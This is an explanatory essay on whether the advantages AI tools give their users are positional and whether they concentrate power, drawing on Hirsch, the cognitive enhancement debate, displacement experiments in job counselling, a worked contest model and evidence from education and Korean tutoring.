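# Whether the advantage AI gives its users is positional, and whether it concentrates power

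## What a positional good is and what the question asks

A positional good is a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. For example, a job applicant who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to polish her cover letter stands out while her rivals still send clumsy letters. Once they all use the same tool, there is still only one job to fill, and she is about where she started. An absolute gain, by contrast, keeps its value when everyone else receives it too. If a patient's doctor uses AI to find her tumour early, her recovery is worth no less to her when other patients also recover.

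Many uses of AI bring both positional and non-positional gains. A student who studies algebra with an AI tutor may learn algebra and may also move ahead of classmates competing for a university place. How much of the gain is positional matters to anyone deciding whether to buy the tool, allow it in an exam or fund it publicly. A separate question is whether an advantage from AI gives a few people, firms or governments lasting control over the rest. A positional gain can leave the distribution of power unchanged, and a gain that benefits everybody can still put a few people in charge, though people often treat the two questions as one.

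### Hirsch, and Brighouse and Swift

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why people in rich countries kept wanting economic growth although its results disappointed them. He never defined the term crisply, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the book. Positional goods are scarce goods whose supply nobody can raise much, at least in the short or medium term, without making them worse. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land, unspoilt tourist destinations and leadership jobs. He contrasted them with the "material economy" of goods such as food and clothing, where technology keeps raising output. As people satisfy their basic needs, they turn to positional goods, which growth cannot supply to everyone who wants them.

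Hirsch described several possible results. A suburb fills up, and a newer suburb cuts it off from the countryside that attracted people to it. Leisure land goes to the highest bidders, so a family whose income rises no faster than its neighbours' gets no closer to owning any. Employers screen harder for leadership jobs, and candidates stay in education longer to reach posts that earlier candidates reached with less. Tyssedal calls this last process a lengthening of the obstacle course, and the polished cover letter resembles it more than the other two.

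The best-known illustration of the argument is a crowd on tiptoe. *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 Harvard Crimson review of Hirsch's book, describes a circus where one man rises on his toes for a better view, and soon everyone is on tiptoe and nobody has gained. The man's first move helped him but blocked some of the view of whoever stood behind him. That loss is a positional externality, the harm one person's improvement does to others by lowering their relative standing. When the others rise in response, the result is an arms race, in which each side spends more to keep its place and the spending largely cancels out. Each person's choice made sense individually, but the choices were wasteful in combination.

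Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch saw positional goods everywhere. Lee grants that there can only be 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and that high barriers to entry make a few professions such as medicine effectively positional. But the number of companies can grow, as can the number of posts in each one, and employers in many skilled trades are constantly looking for more people. Whether a prize counts as fixed depends on the period considered. The objection seems right for the labour market as a whole over several years, but it has less force for a single vacancy this month, which is all the applicant with the letter is competing for.

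Philosophers mostly use a different definition, which opens this section and comes from a 2006 paper by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. Hirsch used the term for the scarce prize, while Brighouse and Swift use it for goods whose value to their holders depends on the holders' place in the distribution. Their main examples are means of competing, namely education, legal representation and political influence. Tyssedal shows how the two definitions fit together by imagining a society of ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. Hirsch noted the converse, that expanding education doesn't make more people well off as long as superior jobs stay scarce. In a competition, AI is usually a means, like education in this example, so anyone who calls an AI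 advantage positional should be able to name the prize and explain why there can't be more of it.

Brighouse and Swift make a more careful claim than the one writers sometimes credit to them, that most goods are partly positional. In *More on Positional Goods*, an early notice of their paper, Harry Brighouse (2004) described such goods as "more pervasive than is commonly recognised" and noted that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. Education is a clear example, since a degree can help its holder beat other candidates and can also teach something. Health also has a competitive side, because a healthy candidate has an edge in the job market, although people value health mainly for itself.

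From this they concluded that taking some of a positional good from those at the top benefits those below in at least one respect, even when nobody receives what was taken, because the good's value depends on rank. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, explains the argument's appeal. A person can accept it without caring about equality for its own sake, as long as they care how well off people are in absolute terms. Tyssedal thinks the conclusion is false, and the ten-person society shows why. If all ten get the same education, there are still only three good jobs. Employers must find some other way to choose, and it may or may not favour the people who lost out before. A ban on AI-written applications would face the same difficulty because it would not create any vacancies, though it could save applicants some effort, which is a benefit if their efforts were cancelling each other out.

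### The earlier argument over cognitive enhancement

Many of the same questions came up in a debate, already under way in the 1990s, about drugs and genetic changes that might improve the minds of healthy people. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, warned that if only the wealthy could easily obtain enhancing technologies, the gap between "the best and the brightest" and everyone else would keep widening, and a biologically improved "aristocracy" might emerge. The council also saw that a free choice could become an obligation. If most children took memory drugs, people might regard a parent who refused them as neglectful. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, traces the fear of an arms race, in which individuals try to out-enhance one another, to the writers Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben.

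The Council conceded that new technologies often reach poorer people once mass production lowers prices, as happened with refrigerators, antibiotics and mobile phones. It also conceded that the gap between rich and poor may grow during that process even as the poor end up much better off than before.

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) argued that better thinking is not a purely positional good. They agreed that if it were, pursuing it would waste time, effort and money, because each person's gain would impose an equal loss on others. But a good memory or a creative mind is worth having whether or not other people have one, and someone who uses a sharper mind to solve a problem that many people share also benefits those who never enhanced themselves. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledged that enhancement could also have competitive effects. If passengers and patients came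 to prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take alertness drugs, workers willing to take them would have more jobs open to them. Economic competition might in time force others to use enhancers or lose access to certain jobs, much as modern societies already penalise adults who cannot read.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) argued in *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* that the enhancements most likely to spread are those that raise productivity, so enhancement need not be mainly zero-sum (a contest in which one side's gains equal the other's losses). Governments might then promote it for the reasons they promote schooling. In remarks reprinted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he observed that a computer is valuable partly because hundreds of millions of other people have computers, and that the only literate person on earth would have some advantages but would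 live in a much poorer world. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom and Sandberg's, because in Buchanan's examples other people's adoption raises the value of one's own, the opposite of a positional externality.

Jefferson and colleagues apply this reasoning to education. If an extra qualification wins one candidate a job that another would have had, the gain and the loss offset each other. But in some sectors, better-educated workers produce more, raise their coworkers' output, and occasionally develop a new medicine.

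These replies defeat the claim that such gains are entirely positional, but they don't establish how much of the gain is positional in a given case. Buchanan's argument from productivity hardly applies to an exam that feeds a fixed number of university places. Sparrow argued in *Enhancement and obsolescence* that whether an "enhanced rat race" is a reason to reject an enhancement depends on how fast the technology improves, whether people can update what they have, how far the benefits are absolute or positional, and what kind of society receives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out that if students get good grades by cramming on stimulants, the grades become weaker evidence of learning, a cost that the exchange over winners and losers tends to leave out. The same could happen to the cover letter. When everyone's is excellent, the employer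 loses a way of telling applicants apart, in addition to the effort the applicants have wasted.

Buchanan, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu held that enhancers would not worsen injustice if they were cheap and available to all. *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment*, an essay for the bioethics institute the Hastings Center, proposed to examine that claim by looking at how information technology had affected different groups. The comparison was natural because Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, already counted computers, e-mail and the World Wide Web among the most powerful cognitive enhancements that people had developed. But they cautioned that such external tools, though they could give huge improvements, usually did so only on a narrow task, while drugs gave small improvements, typically 10 to 20 per cent on some test task, that might extend across many kinds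 of thinking.

General-purpose AI has largely removed that limit. As of December 2026, the strongest models write, code and do research. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps on their own. More than a billion people use AI, but the leading laboratories hold back some models that are stronger than any they have released.

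### Position and power

Jefferson and colleagues considered the objection that an enhanced elite might become very good at politics and use the skill for its own ends. This objection is separate from the worry that people's efforts cancel out. The elite could do this even if its members' inventions made everyone richer, so knowing that a gain is absolute is not enough to determine who will be in control.

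Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is then a lasting rise in the ability of a few people, firms or states to decide outcomes for others without their consent. This excludes a company that leads its market for one product cycle, because its lead doesn't last, and a popular supplier whose customers can leave whenever they like, because they consent. In the extreme case, which the researcher Rose Hadshar describes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost everyone loses any meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives, and those in power use their lead in AI to entrench themselves. Hadshar describes this as a risk, and nobody has observed it.

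Since the two questions are separate, a gain from AI can fall into any of four combinations.

An advantage can be positional without concentrating power, as with the applicants and their polished letters. Their efforts may cancel out, and the employer may learn less about them, but no applicant gains authority over the others.

**Absolute, without concentrating power.** Loury (2026), an economist, imagines a nurse practitioner whose diagnostic tools bring her judgement closer to a specialist's. Patients gain from better diagnosis no matter how many others receive it. If clinics can choose among several suppliers, no supplier gains much power over them.

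An advantage can be absolute and still concentrate power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on global risks, Hadshar discussed a future in which the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, steers investment and shapes what the public hears and believes. In this scenario, everyone's income could rise without one person's gain cancelling another's, but voters would have lost control over decisions that matter to them.

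An advantage can be positional and also concentrate power. Brighouse and Swift give political influence as an example of a positional good, since a campaign's strength matters only relative to that of its opponents. If a governing party alone had the best AI for strategy and persuasion, it could win an election, then use its office to deny rivals the same tools and rewrite the electoral rules. The party's advantage would be positional from the start, and it would concentrate power once the party could stop others from catching up.

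Someone judging a particular case must establish four things. It helps to take them in order because each answer narrows the next question. Even if the first step shows an absolute gain, they still have to continue.

1. **Is the gain positional?** Identify what people are competing for and whether its supply can grow over the period that matters. Then compare what the tool gives a person who uses it alone with what it gives each person when everyone uses it. For the cover letter and a single vacancy, most of the benefit disappears in the second situation. For the early diagnosis, little or none does.

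2. **Who gets it?** A low price helps but may not be enough. Loury distinguishes AI that makes already capable people more productive from AI that stands in for ability and so narrows the gap, and he expects the former to dominate at first. He also thinks that the harder thing to acquire may be the judgement to use a tool well, which depends on upbringing and schooling as much as on access.

3. **How long does it last?** The applicant's edge lasts until her rivals open the same program. A lead can survive longer when rivals cannot obtain the tool, or when its holder uses the head start to build something they cannot easily copy. Sparrow's point about updating cuts the other way, because rapid progress can make this year's advantage obsolete and oblige its owner to pay again.

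4. **Does it convert into power?** A lasting lead may bring its holder money or prestige and nothing more. To count as power concentration it must let the holder decide matters for people who have not agreed to it and who cannot readily leave, refuse or vote the decision down. A firm whose AI earns it a fortune has not met that condition if customers can switch and regulators can still overrule it. A smaller fortune could meet it if it bought control over the regulator.

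## How to test whether a gain is positional

To test how far a gain is positional, a researcher first identifies the competition and the people in it. The researcher then measures the lone-adopter gain, which is what one person gains from the tool when nobody else in the competition uses it, and the all-adopter gain, which is what each person gains when everyone uses it. The gain is positional to the extent that the all-adopter gain is smaller than the lone-adopter gain.

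Naming the competition means specifying the prize, the rivals whose chances of winning it depend on one another, and the period in which they compete. For the applicant with the polished cover letter, the prize is one job, the rivals are everyone who might apply for it, and the period is the few weeks before the employer decides.

Both gains have to be in units of whatever people are competing for. If a researcher scores cover letters for clarity, every applicant who uses AI will seem to gain, however many others use it too. If the researcher counts job offers, most of that gain may vanish. The two gains combine into one number:

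positional share = 1 − (all-adopter gain ÷ lone-adopter gain)

A share of 1 means the whole gain disappears once everyone has the tool, and a share of 0 means all of it survives. The share is a rough measure rather than an established statistic, and it only makes sense if the tool helps a sole user.

### A contest between ten people

Suppose ten equally good contestants compete for one prize worth 100. Each has a weight, which stands for the strength of her application, and her chance of winning is her weight divided by the total weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so each has a one-in-ten chance and an expected prize of 10.

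One contestant now doubles her weight with AI. The total weight rises to 11, her chance becomes 2 in 11, and her expected prize rises to 18.2. Each of the other nine now has a chance of 1 in 11 and an expected prize of 9.1, a loss of 0.91. Their losses add up to 8.2, which equals her gain. If all ten double their weights, each has a chance of 2 in 20 and an expected prize of 10 again. The lone-adopter gain is 8.2 and the all-adopter gain is zero, so the positional share is 1.

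Now suppose the tool costs 3. If the other nine have already bought it, a contestant who doesn't has a weight of 1 in a total of 19 and can expect 5.3. If she buys it, she can expect 10 less the fee, which is 7, so she buys. She would also buy it if nobody else had, because 18.2 less 3 is better than 10, and the same holds for any number of rivals in between. All ten therefore buy the tool, and each can expect 7, down from 10 before it existed. The seller collects 30. Part of that may be profit, which is a transfer from the contestants to the seller and not a waste of resources. The hours contestants spend polishing applications, by contrast, are not transferred to anyone.

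A higher fee doesn't necessarily protect the contestants. At a fee of 6, five of them buy the tool and five do not. The buyers end up with 7.3 each and the others with 6.7, so even the buyers are worse off than they were at the start.

The positional share falls if the tool also produces something. Suppose each adopter adds 5 to the prize, perhaps because better-prepared candidates bring in more business. A lone adopter now has 2 chances in 11 of winning 105, which is worth 19.1, so her gain is 9.1. When all ten adopt, the prize is 150 and each can expect 15, a gain of 5. The positional share is 1 − 5 ÷ 9.1, or 0.45.

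| Number using AI | Fixed prize: each user | Fixed prize: each non-user | Growing prize: each user | Growing prize: each non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 15 | – |

*Expected prizes before any fee.*

If each adopter added 10 to the prize, the lone-adopter gain and the all-adopter gain would both be 10, and the share would be zero. If each added more than 10, the share would be negative, because each person would gain more when others adopted too. The share would also be negative for Buchanan's example of the computer, which is worth more because other people have computers.

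These figures leave out the fee, which is clearer to subtract at the end. With the growing prize, everyone gains 5 from universal adoption and pays 3, so the tool is worth having even though nearly half of its appeal to a lone buyer is positional. With the fixed prize, nobody gains anything from universal adoption, but everyone still pays 3. Subtracting the fee from both gains before dividing would give a share of 1.58 in the fixed-prize case. Any share above 1 means that universal adoption leaves people worse off than if nobody had the tool.

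### What an ordinary randomised trial measures

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers give a tool to some people at random, withhold it from others and compare the results. If they ran one on the ten contestants with the fixed prize and gave AI to one of them, she could expect 18.2 and the others 9.1, a gap of 9.1. This is a little more than the lone-adopter gain of 8.2, because her improvement also lowers what the comparison group can expect. In a market with thousands of applicants and only a few dozen in the trial, each rival loses almost nothing, so the gap is very close to the lone-adopter gain.

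But the gap in a trial doesn't predict the gain when everyone adopts. If the researchers treat five of the ten, the gap is 6.7, while the gain when all ten adopt is still zero. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but no closer to that gain. A tool with no positional element could produce the same result. If an AI tutor taught each pupil something worth 9.1 to that pupil, regardless of who else had it, a trial would again show a gap of 9.1. The trial alone therefore can't distinguish a positional share of 1 from a share of 0.

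The usual analysis of a trial assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else receives the treatment, and competition breaks that assumption. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a worst case in which job-search help only changes which unemployed workers get jobs. The paper points out that a standard evaluation would then overstate the benefit to participants, because the control group is doing worse than it would have done without the programme, and would also omit the control group's losses. Evaluators could even judge a programme successful when its only effect was to harm the people left out of it.

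### Varying the share of people treated

The remedy is to treat whole markets differently. Crépon and colleagues did this in France, in an experiment published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. They studied job counselling rather than AI, but their experiment is a model for anyone who wants to measure both gains.

The programme served people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. A caseworker from a private agency was supposed to meet each participant at least once a week. The government paid the agency up to 2,100 euros per person, but three quarters of that depended on the participant finding a job lasting at least six months and keeping it.

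The researchers randomised twice. They sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar ones, then drew lots within each group to decide which market's agencies would offer counselling to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. Then they drew lots inside each market to decide who got the offer. This let them compare people without the offer in markets where others had it with people in markets where nobody had it, which an ordinary trial can't do. If help for one job seeker did no harm to the rest, both groups should have done equally well.

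Among people who were not working at the start, those with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than people in the same market without it. But those without it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in markets where no one had the offer. Relative to those markets, the offer raised recipients' chance of a stable job by 0.4 points, a gain Crépon and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. If 2.5 is the lone-adopter gain and 0.4 is the all-adopter gain, the positional share is 0.84. This estimate is rough, since the 2.5 includes some harm to the comparison group and the 0.4 averages over markets where between a quarter and all of the eligible people had the offer.

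The offer was worth so little partly because only about a third of those who received it enrolled, and those who turned it down still faced tougher competition from those who accepted. For every 1,000 people who enrolled, about 36 found a lasting job within eight months because of the programme. But for every 1,000 enrolled there were about 2,300 untreated job seekers in the same regions, and the programme kept about 48 of them from finding a lasting job. Ignoring displacement would have put the programme's gain at 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. The researchers warn against reading much into the apparent net loss of 12 jobs, because the margin of error includes zero.

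The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. It appears among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. The theory also predicts greater harm in markets where more people had the offer, but they did not clearly find this. They suspect the experiment was too small to detect it. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 per cent of young job seekers, so raising the share of those graduates with an offer from a quarter to three quarters raised the share among all young job seekers by less than ten points.

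The pattern of where displacement occurred is more persuasive. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, reports that in the most competitive job markets, people who weren't offered counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where no one was offered it. Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement in normal conditions. By twelve months, the advantage of being offered counselling had disappeared everywhere. Counselling had mostly helped some people find work a little sooner, while others took longer.

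Statisticians now call this a randomised saturation design. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites experiments on school choice in India and on business training for women in Kenya. The method requires many markets that hardly affect one another. That was plausible in France, where only 17 per cent of the eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move to get it. It is less plausible for remote work, where applicants anywhere can compete for the same post. Researchers also cannot keep a popular chatbot out of half the towns in a country, but a school system or recruitment platform that is introducing its own AI tool can still run such an experiment by giving the tool to different proportions of users in different places.

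### Marketplaces, before-and-after studies and models

Buyers and sellers on an online marketplace all meet in one place, so there may be no separate markets to compare. Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues, several of them at Amazon, argue in *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024) that classical trials are of limited value in such settings, and they develop designs that estimate direct effects and spillovers separately. These designs randomise on more than one side of the market, so that exposure to the treatment differs from one transaction to another. A hiring platform might randomly choose both which applicants can use an AI writing tool and which vacancies they can use it for. An applicant without the tool would then face assisted rivals for some jobs and not for others, and the difference in her success between the two groups of jobs would indicate the spillover. *Randomization Inference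 in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) provides statistical tests for such spillovers.

When nobody has run an experiment, researchers can compare a whole market before and after a tool arrives. If AI improves every application and the number of hires stays the same, applicants as a group have gained no jobs. They may still have found better matches or saved time, so researchers should measure those outcomes too. But other things also change over the same period. The French experiment overlapped with the 2008 recession, and without untouched markets for comparison, researchers could easily have blamed the counselling for the slump. A comparison market that the tool barely reached helps, provided the two markets followed similar trends beforehand. Measuring spillovers from private tutoring in South Korea is similarly difficult because districts where families buy a lot of tutoring differ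 from others in many other ways.

Crépon and colleagues review several earlier studies that compared areas without randomising how many people in each received help. An evaluation of Britain's New Deal for Young Unemployed found no significant effect on untreated young people in the affected areas. A study of training in France found that the benefit shrank as more of the local unemployed received it, which could indicate displacement, and a Danish study found hints of substantial harm to people outside the programme. The programmes differed, so the results may not conflict. But officials often help more people in some places than in others for reasons that can also affect employment.

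A structural model is a set of equations describing how a market works. Researchers fit it to data, then use it to calculate what would happen in situations nobody has observed, such as universal adoption. Crépon and colleagues use one to explain when displacement should occur. In their model, θ is the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of the unemployed. An ordinary job seeker finds work at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ. Counselling multiplies a person's effective search effort by e, which is greater than 1, so a counselled job seeker finds work at the rate e × f(θ). This also raises total search effort, so unless employers open enough new vacancies to match, θ falls and job seekers without counselling take longer to find work.

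Whether employers do so depends on how the value of an additional worker changes as they hire more. If each additional worker is as valuable as the last, firms keep opening vacancies until θ is back where it was, and nobody loses. If the number of jobs is fixed, θ falls until the losses of the uncounselled cancel the gains of the counselled, which the researchers call a pure rat race. Displacement is partial between these extremes, when each additional worker is worth somewhat less than the one before. This can happen, for example, because a firm has a limited number of managers or machines.

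The model separates a "micro" effect, on one person when θ is fixed, from a "macro" effect, on total employment after θ adjusts. These correspond closely to the lone-adopter and all-adopter gains, so the positional share is essentially one minus the ratio of the macro effect to the micro effect. The model also predicts that displacement will be worse when jobs are scarce, which the French data confirmed. The same AI tool could therefore have a higher positional share in a slump than in a boom.

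Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models research assistants competing for a fixed number of doctoral places when AI makes all of them more productive. More candidates then have strong records, so a strong record gives a lower chance of admission, and the assistants can end up worse off despite producing more. Routine work also becomes weaker evidence of effort, since AI can do it. These results are theoretical and follow largely from the fixed number of places, an assumption that is realistic for next year's admissions round but not for a market where output creates new openings. Economists have used data from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work, to study how AI affects the value of written applications in practice.

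### Surveys about relative standing

People may also value being ahead for its own sake. In the best-known survey on the subject, *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked respondents to choose between two worlds. In the income question, which Macko (2025) gives as an example in *Greed and Social Preferences*, the choice is between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. Someone who picks the first world gives up half her possible income to be ahead.

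Solnick and Hemenway asked the same kind of question about intelligence. According to *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias post that quotes their results, people chose to be ahead most often for items such as intelligence and physical attractiveness, and least often for items such as vacation time. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were near the bottom. The intelligence result is the most relevant to AI tools because it suggests that many people would accept being less clever if everyone else were even less clever.

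Respondents' reasons are harder to establish. Someone may enjoy being the cleverest person in the room, or may expect the cleverest person to get the job. *How much do others matter?* (Hillesheim and Mechtel, 2013) reports a classroom survey in which concern with relative standing was also strongest for personal characteristics and income. It links that concern to whether one person's advantage does others tangible harm, beyond hurt feelings. Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such losses are often large economic costs that people cannot easily avoid. On this reading, many people choose to be ahead because they recognize that they are in a contest, not because they are envious.

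The original design gave respondents only two options, and later researchers added a third. Macko let people choose to have the same as everyone else, at the lower of the two absolute levels. Of her 137 participants, 53 chose to be ahead in intelligence, 24 chose the highest absolute level, and 60 chose equality. For education, only 24 chose to be ahead and 53 chose the highest level. Macko cites a 2012 finding by Celse that adding the equal option made people look much less concerned with being ahead. People who choose equality still care about what others have, so the two-option surveys seem to have been wrong more about the direction of that concern than about its existence.

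Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and let them say that they had no preference. The proportion who chose to be ahead ranged from 16 per cent for debt to 33 per cent for income. One question offered a child's IQ of 100 when other children average 90, or 110 when others average 120. It was the only item on which more people chose to be ahead than chose the higher absolute level. People who said that they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose to be ahead, which is some evidence that the questions measure what they are supposed to. The sample was much larger and broader than in most earlier surveys, which makes the lower figures more credible than the original ones.

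All these choices were hypothetical. *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons* (Nieboer, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people doing a real task could improve their rank, at a cost, by means that produced nothing. But even a perfect measure of how much people care about rank would not show what share of a gain is positional. The ten contestants' gains cancel out even if each wants only the prize and doesn't care about rank at all.

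### Common errors

**The group studied can be too narrow.** Suppose a researcher treats three of the ten contestants as the whole competition. When all three adopt, each can expect 15.4, a gain of 5.4. That is 66% of the lone-adopter gain of 8.2, which suggests a positional share of 0.34. The true share is 1, because the seven contestants the researcher left out lose what the three gain. Something similar may have happened in France, where the displaced workers probably included people who were ineligible for the programme, and Crépon and colleagues had no data on their outcomes. A company can make the same mistake if all its staff sell more with an AI sales tool but the extra sales come from a competitor.

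The positional share covers only the contestants, so effects on outsiders, such as customers, need to be counted separately. If ten design firms compete for one contract and all use AI, each still has a one-in-ten chance, so the share is 1. But if AI makes the winning design worth 40 more to the client, that benefit exceeds the 30 the firms spent on fees. Outsiders can also be harmed, as when an employer can no longer tell good applicants from bad ones.

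A high positional share also doesn't mean that a gain is small. If a tool is worth 1,000 to a lone adopter and has a positional share of 0.9, each person still gains 100 when everyone uses it. Another tool might have a positional share of zero but be worth only 2.

**An AI tool can narrow a skill gap even when its gains are entirely positional.** Suppose that five of the contestants are strong, with a weight of 3, and five are weak, with a weight of 1. Each strong contestant can expect 15 and each weak one 5. An AI tool raises the weak to 3 and does nothing for the strong, so everyone can now expect 10. The gap has closed, but the prize is still 100, so the weak have gained exactly what the strong have lost. A researcher who looked only at the weak would find a lone-adopter gain of 8.6, an all-adopter gain of 5 and a positional share of 0.42. When contestants are unequal, the researcher has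 to average each gain over all of them before calculating the share. Here the average all-adopter gain is zero, so the share is 1.

The new distribution may well be fairer, which is a good reason to welcome the tool, but the contestants have no more to share than before. Conversely, a tool that helps the strongest programmers most will widen the gap between them and their colleagues, but everyone may still end up with more work and better pay if there is enough unmet demand for software.

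## What education and private tutoring show about competitive spending

Families competed for school places and good jobs long before AI tutors existed, so economists have decades of evidence on what happens when most competitors buy the same advantage. That evidence needs some interpretation because education is only partly positional.

### Skill and signalling

Educated people earn more, and economists have two main explanations. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) treated schooling as an investment in skill that makes workers more productive, so employers pay them more. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that schooling could raise pay even if it taught nothing. Employers can't observe ability when they hire, but they can see a degree. If able people find studying easier, a degree becomes a signal, something hard to get or hard to fake that tells an employer about a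 person's ability.

Spence's best-known example has two kinds of worker. Weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2, and education doesn't change what either produces. Each unit of education takes money and effort worth 1 for a weak worker, but only 0.5 for a strong worker. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education, y, and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who met the requirement would end up with 2 − y, which is worse than 1 if y is above 1. A strong worker who met it would end up with 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 if y is below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, therefore, only strong workers get the education, and employers pay each worker what they produce.

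Suppose that half the workers are strong and the education requirement is 1.2. A strong worker earns 2, spends 0.6 on education and keeps 1.4, while a weak worker earns 1. If education did not exist, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both kinds of worker would be better off. If the requirement rises to 1.8, strong workers study 50% more and keep only 1.1, but they get the same jobs as before and total output stays the same.

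Becker's and Spence's accounts differ most in what they predict when everyone gets an extra year of schooling. In Becker's, everyone produces more, so people keep much of the gain and the positional share is low. In Spence's, employers raise the requirement and the positional share is close to 1. In practice, neither prediction holds exactly. A signal can raise output if it puts people in jobs that suit them, which Spence's example leaves out. And a real skill may earn less once it is no longer scarce.

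### Evidence that separates the two accounts

Graduates would earn more under either account, so wage surveys can't show which is right. Economists have had to look at how one person's schooling affects other people.

One approach compares the private return to schooling, which is what a year adds to a person's own pay, with the social return, which includes the effects on everyone else as well. In *How Large Are Human-Capital Externalities?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist used old American laws on child labour and school attendance, which kept some boys in school longer for reasons unrelated to their ability. A man's own schooling raised his pay by about 7 per cent a year. A one-year rise in his state's average schooling raised it by less than a further 1 per cent, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. If schooling had been purely positional within each state, other people's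 schooling should have lowered a man's pay by roughly as much as his own raised it. This is good evidence that basic schooling builds skill, but much weaker evidence about the tenth hour of weekly exam practice, because the laws mainly affected boys who would otherwise have left school early.

Kevin Lang and David Kropp had used attendance laws differently in 1986. If schooling only builds skill, a law that keeps pupils in school until 16 should affect only those who would have left sooner. If it also sends a signal, pupils who had planned to leave at 16 have a reason to stay until 17, because employers can no longer tell them apart from those the law kept in school. Lang and Kropp found that enrolment rose among pupils whom the laws did not bind, which suggests that signalling matters too.

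Other researchers measure relative education, which is a person's rank among people of the same age rather than their years in school. Jonathan Horowitz found in 2018 that as degrees became more common in the United States, having one did less to help people get intellectually demanding jobs. That fits Hirsch's picture of a lengthening obstacle course, but it also fits Becker's account, because employers pay less for a skill that many people have. The decline alone therefore can't show that education is positional.

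Education is probably most positional where pupils already have the basics and are competing for a limited number of places. *The Rug Rat Race* (2010), by Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey, describes such a case in the United States, where parents began spending much more time on their children in the mid-1990s. The increase was greatest among college graduates, which was surprising because their pay was rising and they gave up more income for each hour away from work. The Rameys argue that the number of young people heading for college had grown faster than the number of places at sought-after colleges, so parents spent more hours preparing their children to compete.

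A comparison with Canada, where families compete less fiercely over which university a child attends, showed no similar rise in the time graduate parents spend with their children. This is suggestive, but the two countries differ in other ways. The time is also not entirely wasted, since a child driven to a violin lesson for the sake of a college application may still enjoy the violin and the time with a parent.

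### What Korean families buy

In South Korea, families mostly compete with money and with their children's time. In 2024, 80 per cent of pupils received private tutoring, and families spent a record 29.2 trillion won on it even though the number of pupils was shrinking. Spending fell to 27.5 trillion won in 2025, when the richest households spent 662,000 won a month per student and the poorest 192,000. Poorer families nevertheless sacrifice a larger share of their income. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) shows that the poorest fifth of families in its sample spent 8.4 per cent of their income on private education for each child, while the richest fifth spent 5.1 per cent.

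The economist Dongwoo Kim (2026) reports in *The Race for Elite Destinations* that Korean children aged 10 to 18 study for 18.2 hours a week outside school, half of that time in private academies called hagwons, and spend another 6.4 hours travelling to and from study. Formal lessons at school take 25.5 hours. The children are competing for jobs in licensed professions, teaching, government, public enterprises and large firms. About 18 per cent of adults aged 30 to 45 hold such a job.

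The benefits of spending on private tutoring are surprisingly hard to detect. Dongwoo Kim followed pupils in their last year of high school in 2004. Those whose families spent more on tutoring scored higher on the university entrance exam, but they also came from richer homes and attended better schools. When he compared pupils at the same school with similar family incomes and similar teacher ratings, doubling a typical family's spending was associated with a rise of only 0.2 percentile points, and even the upper end of the margin of error was 0.64 points. He found no measurable effect on whether pupils had entered a preferred job about a decade later, or on their wages at 29.

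He concludes that most of the spending is positional. But if tutoring did nothing for anyone's score, the lone-adopter gain would be zero, and rivals would have no advantage to cancel. More likely, families have already bought so much tutoring that a little extra barely helps, while a child who stopped altogether would fall behind. Comparing families who spend different amounts can't show how far a child would fall behind by stopping. Parents may also buy extra lessons for a child who is struggling, which would hide some of the benefit. Dongwoo Kim cites work by de Silva that fits diminishing returns. On average, tutoring had almost no effect on college entry, but it helped pupils whose parents had little education, and it helped less where spending was already high.

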